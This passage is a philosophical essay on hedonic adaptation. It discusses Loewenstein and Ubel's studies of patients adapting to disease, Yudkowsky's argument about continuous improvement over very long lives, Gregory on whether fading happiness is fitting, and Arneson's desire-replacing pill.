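Loewenstein and Ubel report several attempts to separate these possibilities. Rescaling does happen, since older people understand "perfect health" differently from the young and so report a smaller decline in their health than they would on a constant scale. To test whether this accounts for patients' high ratings, researchers asked people with and without diabetes or emphysema to rate the quality of life in 26 other circumstances, from dandruff and a long commute to quadriplegia, and then in one of the two diseases. If patients had merely shifted their scale, they should have given higher ratings to everything. They rated the other circumstances much as people without the diseases did, but they rated their own disease as less bad than those people did and ranked it as milder relative to the other circumstances.

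Patients might also report being happier than they are when their doctors ask. Researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and asked about their life satisfaction. They told half that the call came from the clinic that treated them, and the other half that it came from a university surveying people in the area. The two groups' average answers did not differ.

Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that the patients have truly adapted. The ranking test is good evidence against a general inflation of ratings, but patients may also rank their disease as mild because they know what it is like, whereas healthy people have to imagine it. Someone who knew that diabetes was bearable could rank it as mild from the day of the diagnosis. The test therefore shows that healthy people overestimate how bad these diseases are, but it is weaker evidence that patients' feelings changed over time. Rescaling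 also can't explain the panel results, because if disabled people become more generous in rating their lives, their satisfaction has fallen by more than they report.

### Why neither feelings nor choices are enough

Loewenstein and Ubel accept that people adapt and use this as an argument against judging public policy by how people feel. If people with kidney failure or paraplegia feel almost as well as others, a government that measured only feelings would have little reason to prevent either condition. But many patients would give up part of their remaining lives to be healthy. In one study, people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties, had moods similar to other people's. Yet when researchers asked them to imagine that they had ten years left, the median patient would have given up 18 months to have normal bowel function for the rest. In an older study,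 many dialysis patients would have given up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

Perhaps these patients still underestimate how well they have adapted, and would enjoy health less than they expect. Research on people's fear of disability counts somewhat against this. Participants recalled good and bad events in their lives and considered how their feelings had changed over time. In one study, this exercise led people to rate life with paraplegia or an amputated leg higher. In another, it had no significant effect on how many years of life they would give up, or how great a risk of death they would accept, to avoid paraplegia, amputation, a colostomy or chronic pain. Correcting people's forecasts of their feelings does not seem to remove their preference for health, so the preference probably has some other basis as well.

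Loewenstein and Ubel suggest that people care about the range of things they can do, which illness reduces, even if they can be cheerful within a narrow range. People also care about the meaning of what they do and the story of their lives. A connoisseur may enjoy an ordinary glass of wine less than a beginner does, but few connoisseurs would choose to lose their discernment.

Their most striking evidence concerns the last month of life. Participants read about two patients who both spent 30 days in intensive care before dying, one with worse pain control, less say in treatment and surroundings, and less support for the family. Participants could then shorten the better-treated patient's life until the two lives seemed equally good. Three-quarters gave up some healthy life for better care in at least one comparison, and the median amount given up to improve all aspects of care was 8.3 months.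 Loewenstein and Ubel infer that people value a good death beyond the comfort it brings during that month. That may be right, but people also pay little attention to duration when they judge an episode, as the colonoscopy patients did, so some participants may have failed to weigh eight months against one.

Choices are no better as a sole measure, because a standard based only on choice gives no way to identify a mistake. When preferences change, the evaluator also has to favour either the old ones or the new ones, the same difficulty as with A and B. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that policymakers will have to combine both kinds of evidence in a way that depends on the case.

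This advice is sound, but it gives no rule for cases where the two kinds of evidence conflict, and those cases prompted the argument. The best available evidence for comparing states like A and B would come from people who have lived in both long enough to get used to them. They don't have to imagine either state, and their willingness to give something up for one of them can reflect more than mood. Their memories may still mislead them, and no such people exist for states that nobody has lived in yet.

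### Whether a good future needs steady gains

If people get used to everything, a very long life could seem to require endless improvement. In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky (2009) asks whether the universe holds enough for someone with a greatly extended life to keep improving that life faster than she adapts. He attributes adaptation to evolution, since an animal that was content with what it had would rarely leave the most offspring. In simulations by Dubey and colleagues, learners earned more when they kept raising their aspirations, which supports a similar explanation. Yudkowsky hesitates to remove the tendency to adapt, partly because comparison with lesser events may be part of what makes good events good, and partly because removing it comes close to removing boredom. He therefore first asks what better surroundings could achieve.

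He assumes that a mind's life must get 2 percent better each year, and that the value of its life can grow at most with the cube of its size. At 2 percent a year, value grows a thousandfold in about 350 years, which requires ten times as much matter. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the mind could grow tenfold at most 80 times and would run out of matter after about 28,000 years. If value grew only in proportion to size, it would run out after about 9,300 years.

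Yudkowsky doubts that a brain redesigned to record pleasure as a number would feel greater pleasure just by recording a larger one. The number itself would be easy to increase, since an ordinary 64-bit number can go up to about 10³⁰⁸ and larger formats are easy to design. Improvement is far easier to sustain if a life needs to get better by only a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. On many theories of cosmology, a mind that grows at this steady rate could last until the end of the universe, with room for its children too.

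Yudkowsky considers a percentage because of Weber's law, the finding that people notice a change in a stimulus only if it is large enough in proportion to the original stimulus. The running example doesn't include Weber's law, because it measures gains as differences. If her living standard rises by d in every period and her reference point closes a share a of the gap, the gap settles at d/a. With a at 0.25, a rise of 0.5 per period gives her a lasting gain of 2. Readers of the post proposed a method that requires even less improvement, in which her circumstances decline very slowly and then improve in one step. If she is loss averse, this fails unless the decline is too slow for her to notice, because the small losses add up to more than the gain.

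More importantly, the person in the running example can have a good life without any improvement, because her level counts too. Endless growth is necessary only if levels count for nothing, as in prospect theory's value function. The lottery winners' lasting satisfaction suggests that levels count for something. Yudkowsky also mentions twin studies according to which up to 80 percent of the variation in happiness is genetic, or at least comes from something identical twins share even when raised in different homes. He is reluctant to alter minds, but if each person drifts back to a fixed level of happiness whatever happens, he would remove this tendency without hesitation.

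### Whether it is a mistake to get used to things

One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that getting used to things can be wrong, because a feeling that fits an event should not fade while the event remains as good or bad as it was. The philosopher Alex Gregory answers this kind of objection in *Take in Your Hen* (2026). Gregory starts from the idea that happiness can fit or not fit a person's circumstances, much as fear fits a dangerous animal but not a harmless one. The natural rule is that people should be as happy as their circumstances are good. Adaptation seems to break this rule. If someone was overjoyed to get a permanent job and now takes it for granted, one of those reactions must apparently be wrong.

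Gregory replies that no fixed rule of this kind can work, because circumstances can always be better, whereas human happiness has an upper limit. If maximum happiness were appropriate only in the best possible circumstances, no finite amount of good would justify any happiness. Setting the maximum at a definite level of goodness also fails. Gregory imagines a person whose realistic prospects lie between 5 and 10 units. If the maximum is set at 1,000 units, she should never be more than faintly happy, and if it is set at 2, she should be almost perfectly happy whatever happens to her. Neither rule would let her respond properly to the changes she actually experiences.

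So the standard for what merits great happiness has to shift with a person's circumstances. The arrival of clean water might merit 80 percent of maximum happiness in someone who has never had it, and 55 percent in someone with better prospects. Gregory adds that the shift should be fairly quick. A person who stayed overjoyed about her wedding for decades would have little room left to respond to further good news. The same goes for misfortunes, so a person with arthritis may rightly become less sad about it even though it is still bad.

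This argument depends on happiness having a limit and on people being unable to respond to very fine differences. Without the second condition, happiness could rise ever more slowly towards the limit, with a different degree of happiness for every level of goodness. Gregory considers such a curve and rejects it because the differences at the high end would be tiny. The second condition is plausible, and some neurons similarly adjust their limited firing rates to the range of rewards on offer.

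Gregory sets aside whether adaptation is good for people. It may be bad for them, since one estimate Gregory cites is that it removes 60 percent of the long-run effect of higher income on happiness, but it also spares people in bad circumstances from constant misery. Gregory's argument relies on a scale of goodness that stays fixed while happiness changes. If a person with clean water and a person without it are equally happy, and both feelings are fitting, their circumstances can still differ greatly in value. Someone who accepts this argument has a reason not to treat equal happiness as equal welfare when comparing future states.

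### When people come to want different things

In the comparison of A and B, the person wanted both goods throughout and only her reference point moved, so the same level utility applied to both states. Other changes alter what a person wants. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a pill that would make him stop caring about his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and give him new desires that are easier to satisfy. The essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts the case so that after taking the pill he would happily spend his days reading about science. His life is already very good, but the pill would raise his lifetime well-being by any measure based on his feelings or on how far his desires are satisfied.

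If only such measures matter, he ought to take the pill even if he hates the idea. According to the essay, taking it would be worse for him, because satisfying new desires cannot make up for abandoning what he already cares about. The desires the pill creates will exist only if he takes it, so by refusing he neglects no desire that he has or ever will have. His case therefore differs from those in which people are wrong about their own good because they overlook feelings they are going to have. Arneson is more neutral. He thinks that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. The essay objects that this would leave us without a reason to prevent the accident.

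The essay favours a preference-affecting view, on which it is good to satisfy the preferences people have but not good in itself to create new preferences and satisfy them. This explains what is wrong with the pill, but the view handles ordinary changes in preference less well. Someone who loses the use of her legs may give up mountain biking and come to love playing the cello. If new satisfactions never make up for old frustrations, her years of music do nothing to offset her loss. On versions of the view that consider only existing preferences, the answer also changes once the new desires are in place. It would be wrong to give Arneson the pill and, a year later, just as wrong to give him the antidote, so each state is again better by the preferences he has while in it. The essay rejects a compromise that would let new desires outweigh old ones only when the improvement is large enough,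 because it still imposes on a person a standard that is not hers.

The dialysis patients' mood has largely recovered, but many would still give up years of life for working kidneys, so they have neither lost the old desire nor replaced it. A patient who no longer wanted her old life back would be in a different position, even if she reported the same mood when the handheld computer prompted her.
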